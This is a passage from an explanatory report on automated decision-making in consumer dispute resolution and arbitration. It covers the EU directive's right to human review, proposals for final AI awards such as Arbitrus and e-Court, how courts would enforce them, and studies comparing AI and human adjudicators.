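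The Council also wanted the recital to limit the role of software, and its draft stated that automated means should "assist the natural persons in charge of ADR, but not replace them". That sentence would have made the directive lean towards allowing AI only as an adviser, but the adopted recital omits it. Portolano Cavallo's *ADR in the digital era*, a law firm's commentary, accordingly presents notice and human review as the conditions that legislators chose instead of an outright ban.

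Still, the directive does not expressly allow software to decide alone. Recital 21 describes automated means that "help ADR reach an outcome", and Article 6 is still written on the assumption that natural persons are in charge. The safest reading is that a person must be responsible for the procedure but need not examine each case before the outcome is issued. An entity that wanted to settle washing-machine claims automatically would have a reasonable but uncertain legal basis.

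It would also have to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has its own provisions on automated decision-making. The Council's draft recital included a reminder of those provisions for ADR entities. The final recital omits the reminder, but the amended Article 5 still requires ADR entities to process personal data in line with the GDPR, so an entity that offers a review under the directive must also meet the GDPR's requirements.

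### What happens after someone asks

The directive creates the right to request a review but leaves most of the procedure to national law or to the ADR entities themselves.

| Question | What the directive provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How long does a party have to ask? | No deadline | Whether an entity may allow only a few days |
| Does the outcome take effect meanwhile? | A proposal binds nobody until the parties accept it | Whether a binding outcome is suspended |
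| How much does the reviewer examine? | A qualified person reviews the outcome | Whether she starts afresh and accepts new evidence |
| Must she give reasons? | The parties receive written grounds for the outcome | Whether she must answer the objection if she confirms it |
| Can the review make things worse? | No rule | Whether a party who asks risks losing what it has won |

A short deadline for requesting human review could make the right to it almost useless. The buyer has to read the outcome, work out what is wrong with it and perhaps find advice, which she could hardly do in three days. The 2013 directive gives her a "reasonable period of time to reflect" before she consents to a proposal, and a national legislator could easily apply the same standard to requests for review. Entities still need some deadline, because a trader who has paid 250 euros should be able to close its file.

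The entity normally has 90 days from receiving the complete file to make the outcome available, or longer if the dispute is highly complex. If the software takes two minutes, plenty of time is left for a review. But the entity could deliver the automated outcome on day 88, treat its duty as complete and leave the request for review in a queue with no time limit.

Whether the outcome takes effect during the review matters a great deal if it binds the trader, but hardly at all if it is a proposal, since the buyer can decline it and wait. If the trader has to pay 400 euros at once and then wins the review, it must recover the money from a consumer who may have spent it on another washing machine. If the trader doesn't have to pay until the review is over, it can ask for a review of every outcome to delay paying. Suspending the outcome but setting a short deadline for the review would largely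 solve both problems.

A delay in the review can also prevent the buyer from suing. Under the 2013 directive, the time limit for suing must not run out during an ADR procedure whose outcome is not binding, but this rule was written before the right to review existed. If the procedure ends when the software issues its proposal, the time limit might expire while she waits for the reviewer. National law could prevent this by stating that the review is part of the procedure.

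The depth of the review probably matters most. "Reviewed" can mean that a person read the whole file and decided the case afresh, or that she read the proposal and checked only for obvious mistakes. Suppose the software proposed 250 euros because it rated as doubtful the buyer's claim that she had followed the loading instructions. A reviewer who starts afresh might believe the buyer and award 400. One who looks only for obvious mistakes would find the figure and the reasons plausible and leave the proposal unchanged.

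The duty to give reasons is slightly firmer. ADR entities must already give the parties a statement of the grounds for the outcome, including when the outcome is automated. If the reviewer changes the result, that is a new outcome, which she should have to explain. If she confirms it, the entity could argue that the original grounds still suffice. The buyer would then receive one line stating that a person had looked at her case, with no sign that the person had considered her objection.

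The buyer would have good reason to hesitate to ask for a review if it could reduce her 250 euros to nothing. A rule that a review cannot leave the person who requested it worse off would remove that fear, but it would also encourage requests from people with no real complaint.

### National laws and the limits of the directive

None of this is in use yet. The directive entered into force on 19 January 2026, as EAPIL's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 Amending the ADR Framework for Consumer Disputes* notes, but member states have until 20 March 2028 to adopt the laws needed to implement it and must apply them from 20 September 2028.

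The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security announced that it expected to open an online consultation on an implementing bill before the summer. The bill, the *Implementatiewet wijzigingsrichtlijn ADR consumenten*, would amend the country's existing law on out-of-court consumer disputes. In Italy, Portolano Cavallo expects changes to the 2015 legislative decree that implemented the earlier directive.

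Member states may go further than the directive, because it sets only a minimum level of consumer protection. One country could require a fresh decision by a different person within 30 days, while another could copy Article 5(2) into its law. A country could also require a person to examine every outcome before it becomes final, instead of only on request. A buyer's right to human review may therefore be much stronger in one country than in another.

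Many disputes fall outside the directive. It doesn't cover disputes between traders, so the café owner with the same broken machine would have no right to a review unless her country extended the rules to small businesses. It also doesn't cover a trader's claim against a consumer or complaint systems that traders run themselves. If the washing-machine seller's own chatbot refuses a refund, the buyer has no right to a review until she takes her complaint to an ADR entity. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a separate system for disputes with platforms over the moderation of illegal or harmful content.

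The dispute services of online marketplaces are another gap, and probably a larger one. The European Parliament wanted the directive to encourage the Commission to propose binding quality requirements for these services, to complement a recommendation from October 2023, but the adopted text does not include this. Yet marketplaces handle the kind of high-volume, low-value disputes for which automatic decisions are most attractive, as eBay's experience showed.

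A private dispute service can also stay outside the rules by not seeking recognition as an ADR entity. In the same letter that mentioned the implementing bill, the Dutch ministry rejected compulsory quality requirements for unrecognised services. Recognition has commercial value, since consumers have more reason to trust a body that a public authority has checked. But an unrecognised service could still decide cases by software without offering a review, subject to general contract and data protection law.

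### The case for review on request

The best argument for this view is that human reviewers have limited time, which should go to the people who want it. If both the buyer and the trader are content with 250 euros, a lawyer who spends an hour checking the figure helps neither of them. That hour could go to somebody whose claim the software misunderstood. An ADR entity can read files properly if it examines only disputed outcomes, but it may have only a few minutes for each file if it must examine every outcome.

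An objection also makes the reviewer's work easier. A reviewer who checks forty drafts in a row has to look for errors without knowing whether there are any. A buyer who writes that the software overlooked the repair report on page three tells the reviewer where to look. The buyer knows her case better than anyone at the entity and has a reason to study the outcome closely.

Delay can also harm the parties. At British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, where people make all the decisions, the average dispute takes about three times as long as the EU normally allows for ADR. A household without a washing machine may be better off with a roughly correct decision this week than a slightly better one next spring. Recital 21 similarly claims that automation can make outcomes faster and more consistent. The claim about speed is easy to believe, but consistency helps only if the rule the software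 applies is right.

Consumer ADR is also one of the safer places to try this approach. A consumer who dislikes a proposal can decline it and go to court. Even if an entity imposes a solution, it must not deprive her of consumer protections that a contract cannot remove, such as the legal guarantee on the machine. These safeguards make a wrong outcome less dangerous than a wrong arbitral award, which a court would usually have to leave in place. They are weaker in practice, because few people will sue over 400 euros.

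### Who is likely to ask

One objection is that many people with a good case will never request a review. The buyer may not realise that the outcome is wrong, particularly if it comes with two pages of confidently worded reasons. She may assume that a computer has applied the law correctly, or that the reviewer will side with the computer. If she thinks she has a one-in-three chance of gaining another 150 euros, a request is worth about 50 euros to her on average, which is not much for an evening of paperwork.

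Figures on how often people use the new right probably don't exist yet, and the closest evidence is about whether consumers start ADR at all. *Reforming Consumer Alternative Dispute Resolution in the EU* (2025), a recent-ecl post by Sitora Saidova of the University of Essex, cites an EU survey in which one in four consumers had a problem worth complaining about, but only a small proportion used ADR. The EU's online platform for such disputes attracted many visitors but processed only about 200 cases a year before it closed in July 2025. The EU attributes the low use to low awareness, reluctant traders, costs and complicated procedures.

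People who have already filed a claim are more determined than the average consumer, so these numbers probably understate how many would ask for a review. But the buyer would still have to learn of another procedure, understand what it could change and decide it was worth the effort, just after the entity told her she had won only part of her claim.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's default decisions are a closer comparison, although people made all of them. In 2024/25, the tribunal ruled on only about one request to cancel a decision for every thirteen disputes that ended by default or non-compliance. Some of the requests will have concerned decisions from the year before, but few respondents seem to have asked. Nearly nine in ten of the requests succeeded.

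That success rate may mean that only people with an excellent reason asked, in which case the system directed the tribunal's time very well. It may also mean that many others had good reasons but never found out about the decision or the remedy. The figures do not show which explanation is correct. An ADR entity that cited few requests for review as a sign of success would face the same difficulty, because neither satisfied nor discouraged people make requests.

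A right to human review could also make a fair system unfair if one side uses it more than the other. Suppose software decides 1,000 disputes and makes 100 mistakes, 50 against consumers and 50 against traders. The traders have staff who read every outcome, so they request a review in 40 of their 50 cases, while consumers do so in only 10 of theirs. If the reviewer corrects every mistake she sees, 40 consumers and 10 traders are left with a wrong result. These numbers are invented, but large traders do have far more practice at this than a consumer with a single dispute.

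Parliament's negotiators seem to have noticed the imbalance, because their draft recital offered review to the parties, "in particular consumers". The final text gives both sides the same right and makes no special provision for the weaker one. The difference matters most where a country's law binds traders to the outcome, because a trader who can reject a proposal has little need for review.

Review on request can also leave errors uncorrected when cases are bundled. The directive allows ADR entities to handle similar cases together, such as claims from 300 passengers on a cancelled flight. If software misreads the reason for the cancellation, all 300 get the same wrong answer. If two of them ask for a review and win, nothing in the directive requires the entity to correct the other 298 outcomes, even though it now knows they are wrong. People with sufficient knowledge must be in charge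 of bundled cases, so one of them may well notice the error, but the passengers have no clear right to rely on that.

ADR entities could make it easier to request human review by putting a review button next to the outcome, explaining in two sentences what the software relied on, and promising that a request will not reduce the award. They could also have a person check every refusal that software proposes and a random sample of the cases in which nobody requested review. These checks would show whether unchallenged outcomes are usually right. Saidova warns that human review can be complex and resource-intensive, so an entity with a tight budget has a motive to make the review button less noticeable.

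The public will struggle to tell which ADR entities handle human review well. These entities must publish activity reports at least every two years, giving the number of disputes, the share they refused and the average time they took. The directive doesn't require them to report how many parties asked for a human review or how often the reviewer changed the result. National authorities can add those two figures when they write their own laws, and would need them to judge whether the right to human review protects parties.

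## The view that AI may decide finally when the parties agree

Some judges, scholars and companies would let AI make a final decision, with no person reviewing it, if the parties have agreed to that. Most have private arbitration in mind, not the courts. The most senior judge among them is probably Sir Geoffrey Vos, who was Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, until he retired on 30 October 2026 (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026).

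### Freedom, cost and consistency

Companies can already choose the law that governs their contract, where they arbitrate and who decides. Vos (2026), in *AI in Arbitration*, a June speech, saw no reason to treat the choice of a machine differently. If two companies want their dispute "finally determined by a machine", they are choosing for themselves how to be bound.

The American version of the argument relies on the Federal Arbitration Act. *Don't Kill the Baby* (2024), an academic article, notes that sections 3 and 4 of the Act require courts to pause lawsuits and send the parties to arbitration on the terms they agreed to. The article concludes that courts should uphold terms that name an AI system as the arbitrator.

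The second argument is cost. Vos expected that commercial parties would, at least sometimes, prefer a reliable machine decision now to a reliable human one many months later at great expense. For small claims, the realistic alternative is often no decision. *E-Court, robotrechters, digitale arbitrage, wat heb je eraan*, an article from FHI, a Dutch association of technology companies, puts the cost of a debt-collection case in court at almost 500 euros, more than the price of the washing machine in the earlier example. A buyer who would otherwise drop the claim benefits from any system that is right reasonably often, even if a judge would be right more often. The trader may see it differently, because it would keep the money if the buyer dropped the claim.

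Supporters also argue that human decisions are slower and less predictable. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, add that a human arbitrator knows that a company that keeps losing before him will appoint somebody else. Nobody can tell whether this influenced his ruling, whereas they say biased software would leave evidence in its code. This is too optimistic about language models. A programmed rule that the company always wins would be easy to find, but a model's tendency to give tidy business records more weight than an angry customer's account would not appear in the code.

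### What Vos proposes

Vos treats courts and arbitration separately. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (Vos, 2026), a lecture in Sydney in August, he opposes judicial decisions made by machines unless the parties freely give fully informed consent. He doubts that AI could ever be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees, though he acknowledges that others disagree. Either way, he thinks replacing judges would require legislation.

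His earlier lecture in Edinburgh, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026), suggests that dedicated programs would probably start by deciding routine cases, and only if the parties agreed. Human judges would surely still make final appellate decisions about people's basic rights. He has suggested two early candidates, personal injury damages, which are assessed largely by comparison with past awards, and the valuation of shares in shareholder disputes.

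For arbitration, he asks only that the parties agree. His clearest statement is in the June speech, where he discusses "100% machine-made decisions" and finds little reason to worry about them. He was more careful in Sydney, where he saw "seemingly no reason of principle" against competent commercial parties agreeing to "such a dispute resolution method", but he had just described the AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator, which keeps a human reviewer.

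He cites eBay as proof that people already accept decisions by machines, but this evidence is weak because most disputes there ended in a settlement. He also predicted in Edinburgh that acceptance of machine decisions "will rapidly become automatic" once people see how cheap they are. People who accept something automatically have rarely thought about it, so the informed consent he requires may be hardest to find once the practice is common.

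### Arbitrus

Gandall and McLaren run Fortuna Arbitration, an American start-up that opened its Arbitrus service in February 2025. According to LawNext's *Is Arbitrus.ai the First True AI Judge* (2025), the company claimed that Arbitrus could fully replace human arbitrators, cut the average cost from $100,000 to $10,000 and deliver decisions within 72 hours.

The 72 hours run from the end of the hearing. Before that, each side usually has seven days for each step, including the response, the reply and objections to evidence. At the hearing, both sides answer written questions from the system, although LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service* (2025) reports that parties can also submit video of witnesses under cross-examination.

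Arbitrus then decides in two stages. Several statistical models first vote on the result, with more weight given to the more accurate models. The result can be a win for either side, a partial win or a dismissal. Language models then write the reasons. Because the system that writes the reasons did not choose the winner, the reasons can fail to support the result, as one of the founders' own examples suggests. In this invented dispute over health insurance, Arbitrus ruled for the insurer, but its reasons end by suggesting that the refusal of cover "may not be entirely justified", which would give the losing customer good reason to wonder why she lost.

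The founders tested 100 such invented disputes and reported no hallucinations. They graded whether the rulings were complete and cited real support, so the results do not show whether the right side won.

People still have a role in Arbitrus, despite the talk of replacing arbitrators. The founders mention in a footnote that a person reviews the final award because language models are unreliable at arithmetic. A person also confirms any ruling that would end a case early, and Fortuna may assign staff to check other rulings before the parties see them. As described at its launch, Arbitrus was therefore closer to the AI Arbitrator than its advertising implied. However, the AAA-ICDR appoints a named arbitrator whom the parties can challenge, while Fortuna's rules refer to its own employees or agents.

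The savings also depend on the size of the claim. Arbitrus charged 5,000 dollars in total for a commercial claim below 75,000 dollars. The founders estimate that an efficient human arbitrator would need 21 hours at 500 dollars an hour for such a case, or 10,500 dollars. On their own figures, then, the saving is about half, far less than nine-tenths. Arbitrating a claim for 5 million dollars would cost 60,000 dollars. Consumer fees started at 225 dollars, roughly half the price of the washing machine. The service would therefore do little for the smallest claims, where the argument from cost is strongest.

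### e-Court

The Netherlands has already had a private scheme, e-Court, that let software decide, according to its critics. Henriëtte Nakad founded it, and it opened in about 2010. It began with binding advice, a Dutch procedure in which the parties agree by contract to follow an outsider's ruling. According to Advocatie, a legal news site, the council that runs the Dutch judiciary objected to e-Court's use of words such as "court" and "judge", and e-Court became an arbitral body after a critical letter from a junior justice minister. In its early years, judges, lawyers and notaries made the decisions.

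By 2018, e-Court was handling unpaid bills for health insurers. Suppose a woman owed her insurer 300 euros in premiums and its standard terms contained an arbitration clause. Dutch law gave her a month to choose a state court instead. If she did not, the insurer could take the claim to e-Court. A ruling against her was an arbitral award, so the insurer could send a bailiff once a state court gave permission to enforce it.

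Accounts differ on how much of the deciding at e-Court people still did. LOSR, an association of advisers who help people with debts and benefits, published a critical report on e-Court. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the responsible minister noted that this report and the press coverage of it described decisions as fully automatic and based on algorithms. Erik Hanenburg, e-Court's chairman, rejected the label "robot judge". According to Straetus, a debt-collection company, he complained that the judiciary's council used it in public even though the council knew exactly how e-Court worked.

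The minister, Sander Dekker, supported quick and affordable digital alternatives in general but had concerns about e-Court. He told the Tweede Kamer that only insurers could bring cases. A patient whose insurer wrongly refused to pay a hospital bill could not use e-Court, though she could go to a state court or the health insurers' complaints body. The EU's data protection rules also made him uneasy about full automation.

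Sdu's *E-Court en 'robotrechtspraak'* (2018), a commentary from the University of Amsterdam, warned that efficiency was coming at the expense of legal protection. Other critics said e-Court was not transparent, although Straetus replied that many ordinary Dutch disputes committees don't publish their rulings either. Some suspected that e-Court depended on the insurers that sent it work. It denied this to the minister, but the operator of a private scheme that only one side can use has an obvious motive to keep that side content, whether software or a person decides.

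No Dutch court had settled how closely a judge should examine an e-Court ruling before allowing a bailiff to act on it. Dekker told the Tweede Kamer that the judiciary's council therefore planned to submit one ruling as a test case and have the court put questions about it to the Supreme Court. By autumn 2018 the dispute over enforcement had led e-Court to stop work until the Supreme Court answered, and no one had yet established whether e-Court's decisions were right.

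### What each side knew and could refuse

This view depends mainly on the parties' consent, so it matters a great deal how they give it. Suppose a bakery chain and a flour supplier disagree about 40,000 euros for a spoiled delivery. Both have read the laboratory report and know how much they stand to lose. Their lawyers compare an AI service with a human arbitrator, ask how the service handles conflicting evidence, and agree to use it. Either company could have refused and gone to court, losing only time and money, so there seems to be little for a legislator to protect them from.

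Suppose an American buys a washing machine online and clicks "accept" on 30 pages of terms, including a clause that sends every dispute to an AI service. He doesn't know that the drum will seize, or whether his case will depend on a date that software can read or a photograph that it might misread. The seller chose the service and may send it hundreds of cases. The buyer can refuse the clause only by not buying the machine, which won't help if every other shop uses similar terms. US courts, unlike those in the EU, regularly hold consumers to such clauses.

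Gandall and colleagues accept that big companies don't bargain with consumers, and they write of arbitration that "it's largely designed so that you lose". They answer that a customer who dislikes this is objecting to American arbitration law, and that software only makes the loss quicker and more transparent. That is a fair description of the law, but a poor defence of the view that an AI's decision is legitimate because both parties agreed to it.

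They also suggest that parties unhappy with a ruling should amend the arrangement for next time. That could work for the bakery and the flour supplier, who trade every week, but not for the buyer of one washing machine, who has no further dealings with the seller.

e-Court's debtors were somewhere in between. On paper they had more choice than the American buyer, because they could choose a state court after the dispute had begun, when they knew what it was about. But the scheme treated a month's silence as agreement, and people who ignore bills often leave the next envelope unopened too. They could hardly avoid the clause by staying uninsured either, because basic health insurance is compulsory in the Netherlands.

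A fairer rule would accept only an agreement that both sides make after the dispute arises, and would require any individual to actively say yes. This would exclude most consumer cases. It would probably exclude many commercial ones too, because opponents rarely agree on a procedure once they are in dispute, as experience with the AI Arbitrator has shown. The rule could reasonably let companies commit earlier, because they can take advice and negotiate the clause.

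In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation further limits what individuals can agree to. It gives them a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Vos reads the article as apparently preventing such decisions, but it has exceptions, including one for explicit consent. Even with consent, the person keeps the right to have a human intervene and to contest the outcome. An individual in the EU therefore cannot easily agree to a final machine decision, and consent can at most produce something close to review on request. The bakery and the flour supplier don't have this protection because the regulation covers only natural persons.

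### Whether courts would enforce an award by AI alone

Whether an AI's decision is legally an award matters only if the losing party refuses to pay. The winner then has to ask a court to enforce the decision, and whether it is an award depends on how the law defines an arbitrator.

The FAA does not expressly require an arbitrator to be human. Section 5 requires courts to follow whatever method the parties agreed for appointing one, which helps a company that named an AI service. Under section 9, a court must confirm an award unless it has grounds to annul or correct it. But the drafters of 1925 plainly had people in mind. Section 7 has the arbitrators sign their summonses to witnesses, and section 10 allows a court to annul an award for their "corruption" or "misbehavior", terms that do not fit software well.

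In *The Silicon Arbiter*, Evans (2026) concludes from the text of the FAA that courts cannot currently enforce awards made by AI alone. He separates these from awards that a person makes with AI assistance, and leaves aside whether the agreement is valid as a contract. The distinction between a valid agreement and an enforceable award matters because *Don't Kill the Baby* mainly shows that parties may agree to use an AI arbitrator. It doesn't follow that the AI's decision is an "award" that a court must turn into a judgment. Evans wants Congress to address this with new rules on informed consent, explanations, bias, accountability and meaningful review by a court.

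A court that reads statutes by their purpose might enforce an agreement to let AI decide, since the FAA's main aim is to hold people to their arbitration agreements. But a company that wants certainty should not rely on this, because an award loses most of its speed advantage if the other party can resist it in court for two years.

The New York Convention, which covers the enforcement of awards abroad, doesn't define an arbitrator either. A court may refuse to enforce a foreign award if the tribunal's composition differed from what the parties agreed, but that ground would not help a losing party if both sides had agreed to the AI. The court may also refuse if a court in the country where the arbitration took place has annulled the award, or if enforcement would conflict with its own country's public policy. Two lawyers at Reed Smith told Mealey's International Arbitration Report that keeping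 a person in the AAA-ICDR's process eases doubts about whether an award by a "wholly non-human" tribunal would be enforceable. Other contributors warned that awards could be annulled in places such as France and the United Arab Emirates, whose laws require a human arbitrator.

English law has not settled whether parties can agree to make an AI's decision final. Vos thinks a party could at least try to challenge such an award under section 68 of the Arbitration Act 1996, on the ground that the way it was obtained was contrary to public policy. The parties cannot exclude section 68 by contract, so the loser could make this argument whatever the agreement said.

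No statute or court ruling from 2026 appears to allow an award by AI alone. Mayer Brown sees legislatures and courts moving from guidance to binding rules, and the new rules mostly restrict AI. California's ban may have a gap, because it forbids an arbitrator to delegate. If the parties appoint the software directly, a company could argue that no arbitrator has delegated anything. A court might equally well answer that the ban assumes a human arbitrator.

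### Binding the parties without an award

The parties can avoid much of this uncertainty by not calling the result an award. Under an expert determination clause, they agree to accept someone's answer to a defined question, such as the value of a company's shares, as part of their contract. The bakery and the supplier could write that the price of spoiled flour "shall be the figure that the system produces". A contract can already tie a price to a published index that a computer calculates, and a figure from an AI service isn't very different.

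An agreement to accept an AI's decision as final works best for narrow questions with a number as the answer. It is less suited to disputes over who broke the contract, where a court may be more willing to examine how the system reached its result. The parties can reduce that risk by stating in advance which errors would release them from the decision, such as a figure based on the wrong delivery.

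The drawback is enforcement. If the supplier doesn't pay, the bakery has to sue for breach of contract, and it can't use the New York Convention to enforce the decision abroad. Nakad, the founder of e-Court, told Advocatie that binding advice gives no enforceable title and that e-Court's rulings did. An insurer collecting thousands of small debts gains little from rulings it can enforce only by suing each debtor.

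Parties can also deposit the disputed money with a neutral third party before the decision. The third party then pays whoever wins, much as eBay's payment provider could, so the winner doesn't have to ask a court to collect it. The loser could still sue to get the money back, but would have to show why the agreement shouldn't be binding.

### Why a court still has a say

The main objection to this view is that an agreement between two parties doesn't oblige the state to enforce a machine's decision. An award can reach someone's wages or bank account only because a public court and its officers enforce it. Feliu (2026), in *Case Summaries June 2026*, describes a US Supreme Court ruling, *Jules v. Andre Balazs Properties*, under which a federal court that has power to pause a lawsuit for arbitration can later confirm or annul the award. If the arbitrator is a machine, the judge who sent the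 parties to it may therefore have to decide whether to enforce its award.

In answers about e-Court, the minister told the Tweede Kamer that people who choose arbitration give up access to a state court but keep their right to fair and equal treatment by someone independent and impartial. He said it was for the courts to check whether e-Court met that standard. Briggs (2026), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, goes further. He calls the use of AI in judging generally a democratic question that lawyers and judges shouldn't settle alone, because it belongs to the people, and taxpayers in particular. Two companies can't settle that question for everybody else through a clause in their contract.

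Supporters can reply that courts routinely enforce results without examining them or agreeing with them. A judge will enforce a foolish settlement that two companies reached by splitting the difference, and an arbitrator's misreading of a contract usually stands. On this argument, the judge should only have to check that both parties really consented, had notice and could present their case.

That seems right for the bakery and the flour supplier, because the checks are easy and both companies knowingly accepted the risk of a mistake. For e-Court's debtors, the same checks would have been the hard part of the case. A judge would have needed to know whether each person had received the letter, understood the choice and been given a valid clause, and perhaps also whether the debt was real. Checking all of that for every 300-euro bill would remove most of the saving, because a person would have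 to read the file. Without those checks, a bailiff may collect money on a decision that no person has reviewed.

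## Whether AI decides disputes as well as people do

Companies that sell AI decisions make strong claims about their quality. In 2025 Gandall and colleagues wrote that Arbitrus already performed as well as human arbitrators, but their test did not measure this. Other researchers have tested models as judges, jurors and mediators. Their results are mixed and hard to compare, partly because there is no agreed way to tell a good decision from a bad one.

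### What counts as a good decision

In a dispute over a washing machine whose drum seized, the cause of the fault may never be known. Three experienced adjudicators could read the same file and award 400 euros, 250 euros and nothing, each for defensible reasons. A researcher grading an AI decision on that file therefore needs a measure other than correctness.

Many studies measure how often a system agrees with people. This shows whether software could take over without changing many outcomes, but a system that copied people's mistakes would also score well. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on 259 disputed bets from Polymarket, a website where users bet on real events. When users dispute an outcome, holders of a digital token can vote on it. The models agreed with the final result in 71 to 90 per cent of cases. But those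 votes are a doubtful standard. One market, with over 200 million dollars in trades, was on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit by a deadline. He wore a dark jacket and trousers to a NATO summit, but the voters decided that he had not worn a suit in time. Many traders protested, but a model that called the outfit a suit would be counted as wrong.

Agreement with the law as written is a better measure when a rule has only one correct answer. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested models on 101 past appeals to Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6 per cent accuracy on yes-or-no questions about formal requirements, such as whether the appellant had notified the public body. This is good evidence for using software to check paperwork, but little evidence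 of how well it would apply rules that depend on words such as "reasonable", where lawyers could not agree on the answers in advance.

Researchers can measure consistency without knowing the right answer, by submitting the same file several times. But consistent decisions aren't necessarily correct, since a program that rejected every claim would also be perfectly consistent.

Readers can also grade a ruling's reasons by checking whether they deal with each argument and cite real law. However, a language model can write good reasons for a bad result. *Generative Misinterpretation*, a 2026 article in a Harvard law journal, makes a related objection to using models to interpret legal texts. It argues that any person or computer can put words on a page, and that supporters have not explained what more would make those words a legitimate interpretation.

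### A war crimes appeal before 31 judges and GPT-4o

Judges rarely agree to be compared on identical case files. According to *The Judge Variable* (2025), recruiting them for such experiments has proved impractical because they tend to take offence at the suggestion that their rulings are inconsistent. One exception is an experiment with 31 US federal judges, which Posner and Saran repeated with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025).

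The participants decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment used four versions of the case, varying whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent or departed from it. Anyone who applied the law strictly would respond to the precedent and ignore the portrayal.

GPT-4o responded to precedent more than to the defendant's portrayal, as had students in an earlier run of the experiment, whereas the judges responded more to the portrayal. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, describes sympathy as influencing the judges "at the margins". Posner and Saran tried rewording their instructions to make GPT-4o act more like the judges, without success.

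The 31 judges were spread over four versions, or about eight per version, so a few unusual judges could have changed the result. Running GPT-4o many times doesn't solve this problem for the model, because a hundred answers from it are more like a hundred answers from one judge than one answer each from a hundred judges.

Posner and his collaborators later asked newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which state's law applied to a car accident, a technical question that Klerman and Spamann had put to judges in an earlier study. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. But the researchers counted any departure from the law as an error. Some of the judges were applying a flexible standard that allows discretion, so a few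 of their departures may have been deliberate and legitimate.

These results are encouraging for the café owner, whose contract states a two-year warranty. She needs someone to apply that clause, which a model that follows rules strictly should do well. The results are less relevant to the buyer whose trader says she overloaded the machine, because her case depends on whom to believe, and neither experiment tested that.

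### 99 complaints against a cryptocurrency exchange

A test on real consumer complaints comes closer to her case. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment by Kleros, an online dispute resolution service, with 99 complaints from customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Panels of randomly selected online jurors had already decided the complaints, and Kleros gave two AI models the same decision rules.

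ChatGPT 5.5 found for the customer in three of the 99 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the jurors' results. The team then gave the same case files to the next version of Claude, Opus 4.8. It agreed with Opus 4.7 in 88 cases, but ten of the other 11 decisions switched from the customer to Lemon, whose win rate rose from 86 to 95 per cent.

In one of these cases, a customer disputed a charge of about 60 dollars on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that he had authorised it. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong sign of fraud and ruled for him. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but held that he had not proved his claim. A lawyer could defend either position. But a model that habitually made claimants prove everything would be plainly wrong in the washing-machine case, because EU law puts the burden of proof on the trader in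 the first year.

The two versions agreed in 89 per cent of cases, but a program that rejected every complaint would have agreed with Opus 4.7 in 85 of the 99 cases, or 86 per cent. Overall agreement is a poor measure when one side usually wins. The experiment also doesn't show which model was right. Kleros has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells decisions by panels of jurors, but it has published the data, so others can check the counts.

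### A failed exam and a quarrel over a jersey

The least favourable result comes from Poland. Karp and colleagues checked formal requirements and also gave three models the 2025 qualifying exam for members of the National Appeal Chamber, with the same time limits as the human candidates. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, could each search a collection of laws and past rulings.

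On the 50 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 scored 74 per cent and Bielik 70 per cent. Claude answered 20 of 30 questions correctly before running out of time. The examiners were unimpressed and speculated that a person with access to all the legislation would have answered every question correctly. All three models failed the written part, which required a judgment on an unfamiliar case. Among other weaknesses, they cited the wrong legal provisions and argued poorly. When GPT-4o graded written answers, its marks often differed from the official committee's, so a tribunal should not rely on one model to check another's judgments.

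*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about writing. Its respondents rated judgments drafted by chatbots above those by human experts on several measures, including comprehensiveness and accuracy, and were especially likely to mistake Claude 3's drafts for human work. The models were older than those tested in Poland, so better technology can't explain the difference. The graders may explain it, since official examiners who apply a detailed marking scheme will probably notice a wrong provision that other readers miss. Newer models might well pass the Polish exam today, but readers' approval of the prose doesn't show that they would.

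Mediation is easier to test in one respect, because researchers can see whether the parties reach an agreement. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people each play an online seller whose customer complains of receiving the wrong basketball jersey. The seller and customer have also posted angry reviews of each other. GPT-4o played the customer in every case. A GPT-5 mediator joined 55 of the disputes, a human mediator joined 50, and the other 59 had no mediator.

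| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 | 47% |
| Human novice | 50 | 58% |
| None | 59 | 54% |

Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Sellers' messages did contain less negative emotion after the AI mediator stepped in, while the human mediators had no clear effect. The AI also proposed a trade-off, such as a refund in exchange for removing a review, at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. When the two sides cared about different things, deals seemed to be worth more to them with AI mediation, but that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

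The human mediators were online survey workers without professional training, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-5 mediates better than an experienced mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side valued every issue, information that real parties often hide. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the emotions, and its scores matched human ratings only moderately well for anger and hardly at all for fear.

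### Known weaknesses

The Quebec arbitrator's five invented authorities are an example of hallucination, but they don't show how often AI hallucinates. Karp and colleagues cite an earlier study that found hallucinations in 17 to 33 per cent of answers from commercial legal research tools, which were supposed to draw on real documents. Neither that figure nor the Polish exam covers models from 2026.

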